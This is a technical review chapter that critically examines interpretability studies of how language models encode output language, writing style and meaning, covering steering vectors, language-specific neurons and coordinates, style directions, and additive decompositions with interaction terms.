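*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) proposes that a small set of the residual stream's coordinates controls the output language, and that these coordinates are the same from the middle layers to the last. This is surprising because the architecture gives individual coordinates no special role, although training can give them one.

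Finding the coordinates takes about 50 sentences in the target language:

1. Run the sentences through the model and average the stream vectors at a middle layer, for example layer 20, and at the final layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other and keep the 400 coordinates that differ most. That is 9.8% of the stream in Llama 2 7B.
3. While the model processes an English prompt, overwrite those 400 coordinates at one layer with their final-layer averages, multiplied by a constant. Leave the other coordinates alone.

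A second version compares English sentences with their translations at the final layer instead.

The test prompt asked for a translation into "a target language" without naming one, so the edit had to specify French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese. The experimenters measured how often the output was in the intended language. When it was, they used BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 100, to measure how well it matched a reference translation. They compared the edit with two earlier methods, by Kojima and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues, which find neurons that respond to a particular language and then set or switch their activity.

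| Model | Edit | Intended language | BLEU when successful | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Neurons (Kojima) | 60.8% | 12.5 | 7.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Neurons (Tang) | 72.3% | 21.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 400 coordinates | 91.1% | 18.3 | 16.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | Neurons (Kojima) | 47.4% | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | Neurons (Tang) | 63.7% | 22.4 | 14.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 400 coordinates | 96.9% | 16.7 | 16.1 |

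The coordinates are clearly better at switching the language, but Tang and colleagues' neurons seem to preserve the meaning better. BLEU covers only successful switches, so a method that succeeds less often may be scored on easier sentences. Spanish in Llama 2 7B avoids this problem because both methods succeeded about 98% of the time, and there the neurons scored 20.8 and the coordinates 17.3. BERTScore, which compares meanings using another model's internal vectors and penalizes different wording less, was almost the same for the two methods, at 0.935 and 0.929 for Llama 2 7B overall. The comparison of switching rates may also favor the coordinates slightly, because the experimenters searched for the best layer and strength for their own edit but ran the neuron methods with the published settings.

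In other models, the edit reached the intended language 93.9% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B but only 55.6% for Aya 23 8B. On a harder task, answering questions from a passage, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 51.1 in English to 20.5 after the edit. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because the model had to translate an answer that it would otherwise have copied.

Some of these 400 coordinates may simply be ones that change a lot between layer 20 and the end, whatever the target language. Two random sets of 400 out of 4,096 would share about 39 coordinates. The sets for Chinese and Japanese share 193 and those for French and Spanish share 152, perhaps because the languages in each pair are similar. But even the sets for French and Japanese share 88, more than twice the number expected by chance. Overwriting 400 equally variable coordinates from outside the set would show how much the choice of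 coordinates matters.

Using more coordinates switched the language more often but lowered BLEU. This suggests that the additional coordinates carry some of the meaning, much as larger language subspaces did in the previous section.

### How much of the answer survives?

A translation score is only a loose test of whether meaning is preserved, so Srivastav also checked whether a model could still answer questions after being pushed along a single language axis. He gave 200 English multiple-choice science questions to Qwen 3.5-2B and pushed the model towards Chinese.

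| Condition | Correct | Gave a valid answer | Reasoned in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Asked to use Chinese | 85.5% | 99.0% | 70.5% |
| Moderate push | 80.5% | 87.0% | 98.0% |
| Strong push | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Most of the accuracy lost under the moderate push came from answers in the wrong format. Of the 174 valid answers, 92.5% were correct, although the questions that still got a valid answer may have been easier than the rest. Some loss is also expected from working in Chinese, since asking for Chinese without a push lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. The difference in accuracy between asking and pushing could be due to chance (p = 0.132). The strong push produced Chinese every time but no usable answers, so a high language score alone does not show that the answers are usable.

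The effect of a push depends on its direction as well as its size. At layer 18, a push towards Chinese raised the share of Chinese characters to 0.994, compared with 0.027 for a push of the same size in a random direction. Pushing towards English was easier than pushing away from it in all eight combinations of model and language pair that included English. In Qwen 3.5-9B, pushes towards English succeeded in 82.5% of outputs across all layers and strengths, while pushes towards Chinese succeeded in 6.6%. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction had a consistent advantage. These results suggest that language is not a component that can be exchanged freely, since replacing English with Chinese was harder than the reverse.

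### Neurons that move the vector

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, ask which parts of the model move a vector from one language to another. They looked for MLP neurons whose output brings the residual stream closer to a chosen average vector. Their type 1 neurons, in layers 1–20, move it toward a "shared" average computed from English sentences and their translations. Their type 2 neurons, in layers 21–32, move it toward the average for the language in question.

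They then switched off the top 1,000 type-1 neurons in Llama 3 8B, about 0.2% of the total. Afterwards, the vectors for a sentence and its translation were hardly more similar than those for unrelated sentences, at least for Japanese and Korean. The model also got worse at factual questions it had previously answered well. Its score, initially about 0.65 out of 1, fell by 0.49 in Italian, 0.41 in Dutch, 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. Switching off random neurons lowered the score by at most 0.04.

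These neurons clearly matter, but the results don't fit the hypothesis well. Tezuka and Inoue argue that Dutch and Italian vectors start out close to English ones and so need less moving than Japanese and Korean vectors, yet performance fell by far the most in Dutch and Italian. The neurons may do something else that these questions depend on, besides moving vectors between languages.

Type-2 neurons are more relevant to the target language. They lie mainly in the final layer, and their activity depends more on the language of the text. Related languages also share more of them, with a Jaccard index of 0.51 between the sets for Dutch and Italian, compared with 0.23 for Japanese and Dutch.

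### Rival accounts or one thing?

The same change can be described in terms of neurons, directions or coordinates. Suppose that when a model writes French, two neurons activate and add (4, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 1, −1, 0) to a four-dimensional residual stream. Their sum is (7, 1, 0, 0). One could say that the two neurons produce French, that French is the direction of (7, 1, 0, 0), or that French lies in the first coordinate, which accounts for 98% of the vector's squared length.

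Only the last description depends on the choice of coordinates. If the whole stream were rotated, the same two neurons would still produce French along a single direction, but the change could be spread over all four coordinates. The claim about sparse coordinates therefore requires both that a language direction exists and that training has aligned it with a few axes.

The edits also differ in what they change. Adding a vector along one direction leaves all orthogonal components unchanged. Overwriting 400 coordinates replaces everything in a 400-dimensional subspace, including any meaning stored there. Switching off a neuron removes a contribution that varies from token to token. One edit can therefore succeed where another fails, even if all three act on the same information.

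One could check this by adding up the vectors that the type-2 neurons for Japanese write, each weighted by its typical activity, and seeing whether the largest entries fall on the 400 coordinates for Japanese. Another check would be to push along a language direction using only those coordinates and compare the result with a push along the whole direction.

The accounts may also describe different stages. In Llama 2 7B, the last token carries the target language from about layer 12, and in Gemma 3 a few attention heads help supply it. Type-2 neurons in Llama 3 8B are concentrated at the very end of the model. If the models work alike, these neurons are more likely to put the answer into a language already set by earlier layers than to determine the language.

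## Is style stored apart from meaning?

Experimenters can steer a model towards a style while preserving much of the meaning of its output, but nobody has shown that style lies in a subspace free of meaning. Some methods assume that style and meaning directions are orthogonal, and others force them to be. The texts used to find style directions also tend to differ in meaning as well as style.

### Pairs that differ in more than style

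Changing a sentence's style also changes its meaning, whereas a careful translation of "The shop is closed on Sundays" changes only the language. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite news headlines in a different style while strictly preserving their content. It turned "Whoopi Goldberg tells racist fantasy fans to 'get a job'" into "Whoopi Goldberg Urges Fans of Racist Fantasy to Seek Employment Opportunities". In the rewrite, "racist" describes the fantasy instead of the fans, and the put-down has become sincere advice to look for work.

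Removing style is just as hard. In *EDITORS Know Your Style!*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) had a model reduce passages to "style-neutral statements". A classifier could still identify the author of 52.8% of the statements from 50 news writers, 33.7% from 50 bloggers and 27.2% from 30 literary authors. Random guessing would be right 2–3% of the time. As with the neutral abstracts of Popp and colleagues, the classifier may be using leftover style or the author's usual subject matter.

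### Three ways to find a style direction

The simplest method is to take a difference of averages, which is how most steering vectors are computed. This cancels shifts in meaning that vary from pair to pair, but not those that recur. Suppose the horizontal axis is style and the vertical axis is meaning. If formal rewriting moves one text by (2, 3) and another by (2, −3), the average is (2, 0), which is pure style. But if formal rewrites always weaken a claim a little, so that every text moves by (2, −0.5), the average will include the −0.5 shift in meaning however many texts we use.

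The second method applies singular value decomposition to the paired differences, as with the paired residuals for language, so shifts that cancel in the average still count. If the differences are (2, 3) and (2, −3), their squares add up to 8 along the style axis and 18 along the meaning axis, so the top "style" direction lies entirely along the meaning axis.

The third method needs no pairs. *Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) sampled 30 answers to the same prompt with increased randomness, averaged each answer's vectors in the second-to-last layer, and took the two directions in which these averages varied most. It then steered the model both ways along each direction and had another model name the stylistic difference in one word. For a prompt asking for a message to a team, one direction ran from "Hey Team!" to "Greetings esteemed colleagues", and the other model labelled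 it "formality".

Eight people listed the style controls they wanted for each of 20 prompts. On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the labels matched a control someone had listed. The same analysis of sentence embeddings of the answers, instead of the model's activations, gave 38.4% and mostly picked up length and shared vocabulary. The activations therefore seem to add information that the embeddings lack, although an encoder trained to represent style would be a stronger baseline. On DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the method reached only 35.3% because the directions with the most variation mainly concerned formatting.

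The matching was fairly generous. A label counted if its embedding was similar enough to any of the roughly 31 requests people made for that prompt, about four per person. In one run that scored 62.5% by this rule, only 25% of the labels matched exactly. A label such as "formality" might match a request for most prompts, so a useful control would be to score each prompt's labels against the requests for a different prompt.

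None of this tests whether the axes are free of meaning. The method forces the two axes to be at right angles to each other. The 30 answers also differ in content, since two descriptions of a night market may mention different stalls. The labelling model was told not to name the subject matter, so even an axis that mainly tracked content would have got a stylistic label. People judged the pushed texts to fit their labels in 75.6% of ratings, but nobody checked whether the meaning had stayed the same.

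### A right angle assumed, and one imposed

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dressing Up LLM*, developed a method called DRESS, which makes Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat answer in the style of Shakespeare or of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. They used GPT-4 to write plain versions of stylised answers and stylised versions of plain ones. The method has three steps:

1. Train a probe on each attention head to tell the two versions apart, and keep the heads where it does best.
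2. In each of these heads, apply singular value decomposition to the paired differences and keep the top K directions, v₁ to v_K.
3. While the model writes, add a multiple αᵢ of each direction vᵢ to the head's internal vector, before the head writes to the residual stream.

The multiples are

αᵢ = λ(1 + γᵢ)⟨m, vᵢ⟩

where m is the average difference between the styles and λ sets the overall strength. The term γᵢ, between −1 and 1, adjusts the push for each token according to how its activation differs from the average for the target style. Without γᵢ, the edit is just a multiple of the average difference with everything outside the K directions removed. In the example above, the average difference along the meaning axis is zero, so DRESS would not push along it.

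Ma and colleagues hypothesise that style lies in a subspace orthogonal to meaning, because random directions in a very high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal with high probability. They don't estimate a meaning subspace, so they can't measure the angle between the two. The argument is also weaker inside a 128-dimensional attention head, where two random directions have a typical inner product of 0.09, more than five times the figure for a 4,096-dimensional residual stream.

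The evidence offered for separation is that in one head, stylised and plain texts differ along v₁ and v₂ but hardly along the first two discarded directions. This is expected because the method ranks directions by how much the paired texts differ along them. A better check would be to project texts with different meanings but the same style onto v₁ and v₂. If those directions carry no meaning, the texts should have similar projections.

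The behavioural results are more useful. Here "style" is the share of answers a classifier assigned to the target style, and "similarity" compares embeddings of the edited and unedited answers.

| Method | Shakespeare: style | Shakespeare: similarity | *Red Chamber*: style | *Red Chamber*: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with three examples | 98.0% | 0.699 | 93.0% | 0.662 |
| Average difference | 94.5% | 0.715 | 77.5% | 0.636 |
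| DRESS, fixed strength (no γᵢ) | 99.0% | 0.712 | 89.0% | 0.709 |
| DRESS | 99.5% | 0.733 | 97.0% | 0.708 |

DRESS produced more of the style than prompting or the plain average did, and its answers stayed closer to the originals. One question was which of "these" tourist attractions was the most visited, with no attractions listed. The unedited model replied with a request for more details, and so did the model with DRESS, in Shakespearean English. With a rival steering method, the model named the Great Wall and the Colosseum instead. These results are some evidence of causal independence, but it is hard to say how much, because we don't know what similarity a perfectly faithful Shakespearean rewording would get. So 0.733 can't be converted into an amount of lost meaning.

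A style edit can also make answers false. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, using the same model and the same two styles. Truth is only one aspect of meaning, but an edit that makes a true answer false has changed the answer's meaning.

They computed a style direction in each head, and a truth direction from true and false answers. Heads sensitive to both properties had larger absolute cosines between the two directions than other heads. (The reported p-value of 0.0011 is too small for the reported t of 2.71, which gives about 0.007 at best, but the difference is significant either way.) So when someone measured the angle between style and an aspect of content, the directions overlapped.

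Shen and colleagues also report near-zero cosines between the style direction in one head and the truth direction in another. These are little evidence that style and truth are separate, because rotating each head's internal coordinates independently can change the cosines without changing what the model computes. Comparing the directions requires first multiplying each by its head's output matrix, which maps both into the residual stream.

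Their method then makes the truth directions orthogonal to the style subspace by projecting that subspace out of the truth differences. Suppose a style direction s and a truth direction t have an inner product of 0.5. The corrected truth direction, t − 0.5s, is orthogonal to s, so pushing along it no longer affects the style readout. But pushing along s still raises the readout along t by 0.5, because the projection doesn't change how later layers read truth. Stylised and plain texts largely coincide in a plot of the corrected truth subspace, but the projection is designed to remove most of the difference between them.

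Shen and colleagues argue that the projection loses only about K/d of the truth signal, where d is the head's dimension. This estimate assumes that style and truth overlap no more than random directions do, but they measured a larger overlap. The method also scales each push by the singular value instead of the average difference. In the earlier example, the method would act along the meaning axis and pull every text towards the average meaning.

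Even so, the projection seems to help. In the *Red Chamber* style, 50.0% of answers were both true and informative with the full method, compared with 31.9% without the projection. This is probably 36 answers against 23, because all the truth scores in the main comparison are multiples of 1/72, which suggests 72 test questions. Another method scored 59.7% but barely changed the style, with only 7.5% of its answers recognised as *Red Chamber*. Its score gives a rough idea of how the unedited model would do. The style edit alone did not leave the content intact, and the full method recovers much of the loss by pushing towards truth as well as style.

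### What do the parts of an author's style share?

An author's style has many parts, such as tone, vocabulary and the structure of an argument. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) looked for a separate direction for each. They had a model rewrite a sample of an author's text with one aspect reversed, such as replacing figurative wording with literal wording. They subtracted the average activation for four such rewrites from the activation for the original. The analyses below used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

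GPT-4.1 scored 200 rewrites per aspect on how much each of the six aspects had changed. The purity score is the share of rewrites in which the intended aspect changed the most. The last column shows how close the model's writing came to the author's style when the experimenters steered with that direction alone.

| Aspect | Purity | Intended aspect among the top two | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|
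| Vocabulary | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.310 |
| Tone | 0.935 | 0.965 | 0.427 |
| Syntax | 0.870 | 0.940 | 0.333 |
| Perspective | 0.635 | 0.680 | 0.403 |
| Figurative language | 0.505 | 0.590 | 0.463 |
| Structure | 0.255 | 0.510 | 0.399 |

A writer can replace a word and leave the rest of a text alone, but reorganising an argument usually changes its tone and syntax too. The 0.255 for structure is not far above the 0.167 expected from picking one of six aspects at random. The vocabulary direction was the purest of the six and had the lowest style score. Directions from impure rewrites may work better because they change several aspects at once.

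Across 15 authors, all the aspect directions were strongly aligned with one another. Tran and colleagues removed the first principal component, which they interpret as a shared "authorship backbone". The residuals had on average 63% of the original vectors' length, or about 40% of their squared length, and the shared component accounted for the other 60%. For tone and vocabulary, the residuals had only 36–37% of the original length, but for figurative language, perspective and structure they had at least 82%.

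The shared component may not be the author's style. All the directions for an author are computed from the same original text, which alone makes them similar. If t, r₁ and r₂ are independent random vectors of equal length, t − r₁ and t − r₂ have a typical cosine of 0.5. Averaging four independent rewrites for each direction raises it to 0.8. Each difference also includes whatever distinguishes human writing from the model's, because people wrote the originals and a model wrote the rewrites. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the shared component may partly reflect the model that wrote the rewrites. The shared component would also include any details that the model tends to lose when it paraphrases.

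One check is to compute each direction from two rewrites by the model, such as a figurative one and a literal one, so that the model's own voice cancels out. Another is to compare the shared component across the 15 authors, since a component that is the same for all of them can't be any one author's style.

After removing the shared component, Tran and colleagues found that 60% of the pairs of residuals had negative cosines, which they describe as a conflict between aspects. Some conflict is inevitable because the weighted residuals sum to zero, and the weights are positive when all the original vectors point roughly the same way. For six residuals of equal length and weight, the average cosine is exactly −0.2, whatever the vectors represent. This constraint doesn't imply the more specific finding that perspective and structure oppose syntax and vocabulary.

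Steering gives better evidence that the residuals matter. With the shared component alone, the style score was 0.267. Adding the merged residuals raised it to 0.339, and subtracting them lowered it to 0.153. The vector has the same length in both cases, so its length can't explain the difference between them.

Combining directions for four aspects of style gave a style score of 0.485, compared with 0.055 for a single direction that didn't distinguish between them. But similarity in meaning to the source text was lower, at 0.694 against 0.799, and it dropped sharply when the steering was too strong. Some of this drop may reflect different wording. Human judges compared the combined method, run on Qwen3-4B, with a system trained for the task. In this blind comparison on Reddit posts, they preferred the combined method's style in 114 of 185 judgments, excluding ties.

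### Does "style" still contain meaning?

The style scores of Tran and colleagues come from a network trained to represent style independently of topic. Wibisono and Wang tested this network and a similar one on short reviews such as "This tempeh is forgettable and lifeless". Each review was about a food or a drink and was positive or negative, with topic and sentiment chosen independently. A classifier using the networks' style embeddings could tell food reviews from drink reviews with 96–97% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A higher style score may therefore partly reflect similar content.

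They then trained their own method to split a text's embedding into a content part and a style part. The method mainly requires that the two parts together reconstruct the embedding, that texts with the same content have similar content parts, and that texts with the same style have similar style parts. They prove that if a split meets all three requirements perfectly, and content and style are independent, then the content part depends only on content and the style part only on style.

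The split worked almost perfectly on the food and drink reviews. A nonlinear classifier could tell whether a review was about food or drink with 100% accuracy from the content part and 52% from the style part. For whether the review was positive or negative, accuracy was 53% from the content part and 100% from the style part. The test therefore checked directly whether either part contained the other's information. But the reviews followed a fixed template, and calling a positive or negative opinion "style" is questionable, since it changes what the review says. The test also used text embeddings, not the residual stream of a model generating text.

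The separation failed on 20,000 real headlines. For each headline, Llama 3.1 8B wrote one with the same content and another with the same style. For the second, it was told to keep the "grammatical skeleton" and write about universities. For example, it changed "Analysis: Ukraine war forces United Arab Emirates to hedge" to "Analysis: Rising tuition costs forces Canadian students to hedge".

Wibisono and Wang describe this as a failure under narrow style supervision, and the theory suggests why such supervision is a problem. If tone differs between headlines with the same content and also between headlines with the same skeleton, neither part can contain it, but the headline can't be reconstructed without it. No split could then meet all three requirements. The failure is therefore more informative about the definition of style than about how language models store it.

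Wang and colleagues approached the problem from the other side by removing content and training a model on what was left. They used adapters, small weight updates ΔW that fine-tuning adds to a model's frozen weights W. They first trained a content adapter on the style-neutral statements and split it by singular value decomposition. This gives the directions along which the adapter reads most strongly, and they took the top k as content directions. A second adapter then learned from the authors' original texts, with those directions removed from its input x:

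(W + ΔW)(I − VVᵀ)x

where the columns of V are the content directions. The directions come from weights, but the removal acts on activations. Two alternatives that changed only the adapter's weights did worse at identifying authors on all three benchmarks tested. In one of them, the new adapter could not read the content directions, but the frozen weights still could.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the method identified 50 news writers with 80.4% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. However, the adapter trained with content directions removed started from one already trained on the original texts without the removal. When trained from scratch, it reached only 66.8%, and it was also slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the blog and literary benchmarks. So removing content directions does not explain the gain by itself.

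The results for imitating authors are better evidence, because that experiment used no head start. Classifiers recognised the intended author in 55.1% of texts, compared with 44.3% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. The score for keeping to the requested content was also higher, at 68.2 against 59.6. Removing 16 content directions instead of 4 raised this score from 54.7 to 69.5 and hardly changed the style. These directions probably represent mainly the imitated authors' usual subjects, which would explain why removing them helps the model keep to the requested content. This suggests that one can reduce an author's subject matter without losing the style, although the classifiers may rely partly on subject matter.

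### The missing probe

Researchers have hardly tested whether a subspace of the residual stream contains all the information about style. The steering studies estimate a style subspace and push activations along it, but they don't remove it and train a new probe on what is left. Wang and colleagues remove content directions only from the inputs to some attention matrices, so content can still reach the output by other routes. Ma and colleagues used probes and found information about style in every layer, which makes it unlikely that a few directions in selected heads contain all of it.

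A direct test could take matched formal and casual texts, remove the direction between their average activations from one layer, and train new probes to detect formality in texts from another source. A second set of probes would check whether the removed part reveals what the texts are about. When researchers ran the first half of this test for language, new probes still identified the language almost perfectly. Brevity would be a convenient style to try first because it can be measured by counting words, and researchers have already steered it together with the output language.

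## Do language, style and meaning combine by simple addition?

Language, style and meaning could lie along separate directions and still not combine by addition. French has two words for "you", the formal "vous" and the familiar "tu", while English has only one. Choosing "vous" depends on language and style together, so a model may represent "formal French" along a direction of its own. The equation h = m + l + s has no term for this combination, because each part stays the same when the others change.

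### Main effects and interactions

The formula h(i, ℓ) = μ + c(i) + g(ℓ) + q(i, ℓ), which came up earlier for problems and their translations, has room for such combinations. Statisticians call c and g the main effects and q the interaction. To compute them, put the average vectors in a table with one row per concept and one column per language:

- μ is the average of the whole table.
- c(i) is the average of row i minus μ.
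- g(ℓ) is the average of column ℓ minus μ.
- q(i, ℓ) is what remains in a cell after subtracting μ, c(i) and g(ℓ).

Here is a table for two concepts and two languages in a three-dimensional stream:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| CLOUD | (6, 3, 1) | (6, 1, −1) |
| LEMON | (2, 3, −1) | (2, 1, 1) |

The overall average is (4, 2, 0). The CLOUD row averages (6, 2, 0), so the main effect of CLOUD is (2, 0, 0). The English column averages (4, 3, 0), so the main effect of English is (0, 1, 0). Adding both effects to the overall average gives (6, 3, 0) for CLOUD in English, but the table has (6, 3, 1). The difference, (0, 0, 1), is the interaction. Measured by squared length, concept accounts for 4/6 of the variation in the table, and language and the interaction account for 1/6 each.

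In this example, addition fails even though the concept and language directions are at right angles. Adding LEMON's English-to-French step, (0, −2, 2), to CLOUD in English gives (6, 1, 3), but CLOUD in French is (6, 1, −1). Adding the average step for the two concepts, (0, −2, 0), gives (6, 1, 1), which is closer but still wrong. Conversely, if q is zero everywhere, addition is exact even when the concept and language directions overlap.

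An interaction can also make a probe miss information. Without the second coordinate, the English and French columns have the same average, so no linear probe trained on both concepts can tell the languages apart. A probe trained on CLOUD alone can still distinguish them, because the third coordinate is 1 in English and −1 in French. For LEMON the signs are reversed.

A single MLP neuron is enough to create an interaction. Let a be 1 for CLOUD and 0 for LEMON, and let b be 1 for French and 0 for English. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) is active only for CLOUD in French, where it writes some vector u. For CLOUD in French, its contribution splits into an average, a concept effect, a language effect and an interaction, each equal to u/4, so all four lie along the same direction. If layers contain many such neurons, interactions should grow with depth and overlap with the main effects.

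### Words and their grammatical classes

In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in six language models. They studied words and grammatical classes, so each row of their table is a word, such as "walk", and the columns are "noun" and "verb". From six collections of English sentences with grammatical labels, they took 78 word forms that occur at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb. A second table has 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. The models, which have 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters, were three sizes of Pythia and three of OPT-BabyLM. The OPT-BabyLM models were trained on a small corpus of language that children might encounter.

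The interaction q is hard to measure because it is whatever the other terms leave over, so it includes all the noise. A typical word occurred only 15 to 19 times in each class, so its average in each class is inexact. If the true interaction has length 1 and the error has length 3, the squared length of the estimate is about 10 instead of 1.

Houghton and colleagues therefore split the occurrences at random into two halves and ran the whole decomposition on each half. Instead of squaring one estimate, they took the inner product of the two:

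⟨q + e₁, q + e₂⟩ = ‖q‖² + ⟨q, e₂⟩ + ⟨e₁, q⟩ + ⟨e₁, e₂⟩

The errors e₁ and e₂ come from different sentences, so the last three terms average to zero, leaving only the true squared length. They repeated this for 200 random splits. They also tested the method on made-up vectors with an interaction of known size. It recovered a share of 10% almost exactly, even when the variation between contexts was fifty times the variation between words and classes.

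These are the shares in the deepest layer, across the six models:

| | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

For nouns and verbs, the interaction is larger than the class effect. In the embedding layer, the interaction was below 1%, as expected, because the model has not yet used the context to determine the word's class. The shares describe only the variation between the averages in the table. Of the total variation between tokens, the interaction explains 2–8%, and 56–72% depends on the particular context.

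The word effects were nearly at right angles to the class direction. Only 0.33–0.67% of their squared length lay along it, though this was still 3.9 to 13.0 times as much as along a random direction. The interaction overlapped far more with the word and class effects, with 7–24% of it lying in the space they span, 3.5 to 11.2 times the chance level.

In the three Pythia models, the overlap between word and class for nouns and verbs was 0.58%, 0.67% and 0.55%, while the chance level fell from 0.13% to 0.05% as the stream got wider. Houghton and colleagues' conclusion that the components become less orthogonal in wider models is therefore true only relative to chance. The overlap also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. The researchers divided each coordinate by its standard deviation before the decomposition so that a few extreme ones would not dominate. Without this step, the overlap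 in the largest Pythia model is 2.3%.

They then tested whether the interaction carries information about class. They removed the shared class direction from the largest model of each family and trained a separate probe for each word, for example to tell the noun uses of "walk" from its verb uses. The probes distinguished nouns from verbs with 90% and 94% accuracy, and subjects from objects with 80% and 84%, where chance is 50%. Similarly, in the table of clouds and lemons, the third coordinate reveals the language of one concept at a time. Removing an average class direction therefore doesn't remove the model's information about a particular word's class.

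Nouns often follow "the" and verbs often follow "to", so the probes could just be picking up the preceding word. To check, the researchers predicted each word's vector from the vector of the token before it. These predictions accounted for only 8–21% of the interaction in the deepest layer, so most of it arises when the model processes the word itself.

### An interaction from nothing

A model can develop an interaction between words and classes even when they don't interact in the language. Houghton and colleagues trained thousands of small networks on artificial languages in which a weighted sum of vectors for the word, the class, their combination and the context determines the scores of the next token. In some of these languages, the combination had a weight of zero. Networks with a linear hidden layer can't develop an interaction from such data, because a linear function of a sum is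 again a sum. Networks with a ReLU can, and the method detected an interaction in 45% of them, compared with about 5% expected from false alarms.

It was tiny, however, with a median share of 0.56% in the widest networks, compared with 5–24% in the language models. But language models have many more nonlinear layers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of their interaction comes from the language and how much from the network.

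In the ReLU networks, the word and class effects overlapped less than chance when the hidden layer was wide and more than chance when it was narrow. This fits the toy models of superposition, in which features share directions when there are too few dimensions for each to have its own. In the language models, the overlap was above chance at every width.

### Concepts in 135 languages

These experiments concern English words and their grammatical classes, so the percentages don't carry over to how language or style combines with meaning. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, applied the same decomposition to concepts and input languages. He gave the encoder of NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, the words for 101 basic concepts, such as "water" and "night", in 135 languages. He entered each word once on its own and once inside an English sentence,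 "I saw a … near the river."

| | Word on its own | Word in an English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 44.7% | 64.4% |
| Language | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Interaction | 29.6% | 31.8% |

The constant part of each language nearly disappears in the English sentence, probably because every word has the same English neighbours. The interaction stays about the same.

Comparing this with the earlier results on translations requires leaving out the concept's share. Without it, the interaction makes up 54% of the variation between languages for words on their own, so a fixed offset for each language explains less than half. That is close to what Punglia and colleagues found in chat models.

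The 30% is probably too high as an estimate of true interaction. Mathewson had one vector per cell and couldn't split the data in half, so his figure also includes the effects of poor translations and ambiguous words, such as "bark" or "fly". But some of the interaction is systematic. After he subtracted both main effects, the remainders for "man" and "woman" in the same language had an average cosine of 0.35. The average was 0.17 across 15 related pairs of concepts and zero across seven unrelated pairs. Part of the similarity may come from spelling, since related words sometimes look alike, as "man" and "woman" do in English.

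The same design would work for style. The rows would be texts, the columns styles, and each cell would contain several independent rewrites, so they could be split in half. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on pairs of personality traits. They had models play fictional characters and computed a direction for each trait from the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters. They also computed a joint direction for each pair from the characters with the highest and lowest combined scores, and fitted it with a weighted sum of the two single directions.

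For a joint direction of length 1, the part the fit missed had an average length of 0.38 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.35 in Qwen3 8B and 0.19 in Gemma 3 4B. A length of 0.38 is only about 14% of the direction's squared length. Much of the missing part could be noise, since each direction comes from a different set of just twenty characters. Zai and colleagues didn't test whether steering with the fitted sum works as well as steering with the joint direction, which would show whether the missing part matters.

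### Adding two steering vectors

An interaction in the residual stream doesn't necessarily affect what a model writes. Later layers may not use it, and in the single-word translation experiments they apparently worked well without it. So it is worth testing directly whether adding a language vector and a style vector produces both effects.

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tried this with language and conciseness in Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (14 and 32 billion). They computed every vector from activations at the last token of the prompt. The language vector is the average for 260 prompts in, say, German minus the average for 260 in English. It therefore comes from the input language, although it is meant to change the target language. For conciseness, they compared 540 prompts with and without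 an added instruction such as "Be concise", so the topic cancels out.

They scaled each vector to length 1 and tested it alone at four layers and five strengths. Language worked best at the earliest of the four layers and conciseness generally at the next one. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they then added the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with strength 6:

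h₆ → h₆ + 4v(language)

h₁₄ → h₁₄ + 6v(conciseness)

The test used 70 English questions and scored the answers in three ways. Language success is the share of answers that a classifier assigns to the target language with a probability above 95%. The conciseness score is the reduction in length relative to the baseline, so an answer with half as many tokens gets 0.5. Another model rated whether the answer was relevant and coherent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which a single low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.7 but have a harmonic mean of 0.54.

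Steering with both vectors generally did worse than asking the model for a short answer in the target language. The results varied a lot between languages. Llama-3.1-8B did worst and Qwen2.5-14B best.

In one published example of success, Llama-3.1-8B was asked how vaccinations protect individuals and communities, and what herd immunity is. It replied in German that vaccines protect against infections, then added "Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit, keine Schmerzen" (no infection, no illness, no pain). The answer is short and in German, but it contains grammatical mistakes and doesn't mention herd immunity. A relevance rating of 0, 1 or 2 doesn't show whether the model would have said the same thing at the same length in English.

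Combined vectors may also perform worse than a prompt without interfering with each other, because a vector may be weaker than a prompt even when used alone. Detecting interference requires comparing each vector's effect in the combination with its effect alone.

### Do right angles predict success?

The language and conciseness vectors had cosines near zero at most depths, with a slight positive overlap in late layers. Kang and colleagues also tested a third attribute, which was closer to orthogonal to language and combined with it better than conciseness did. They conjecture that orthogonal vectors can be added successfully, but call their evidence preliminary.

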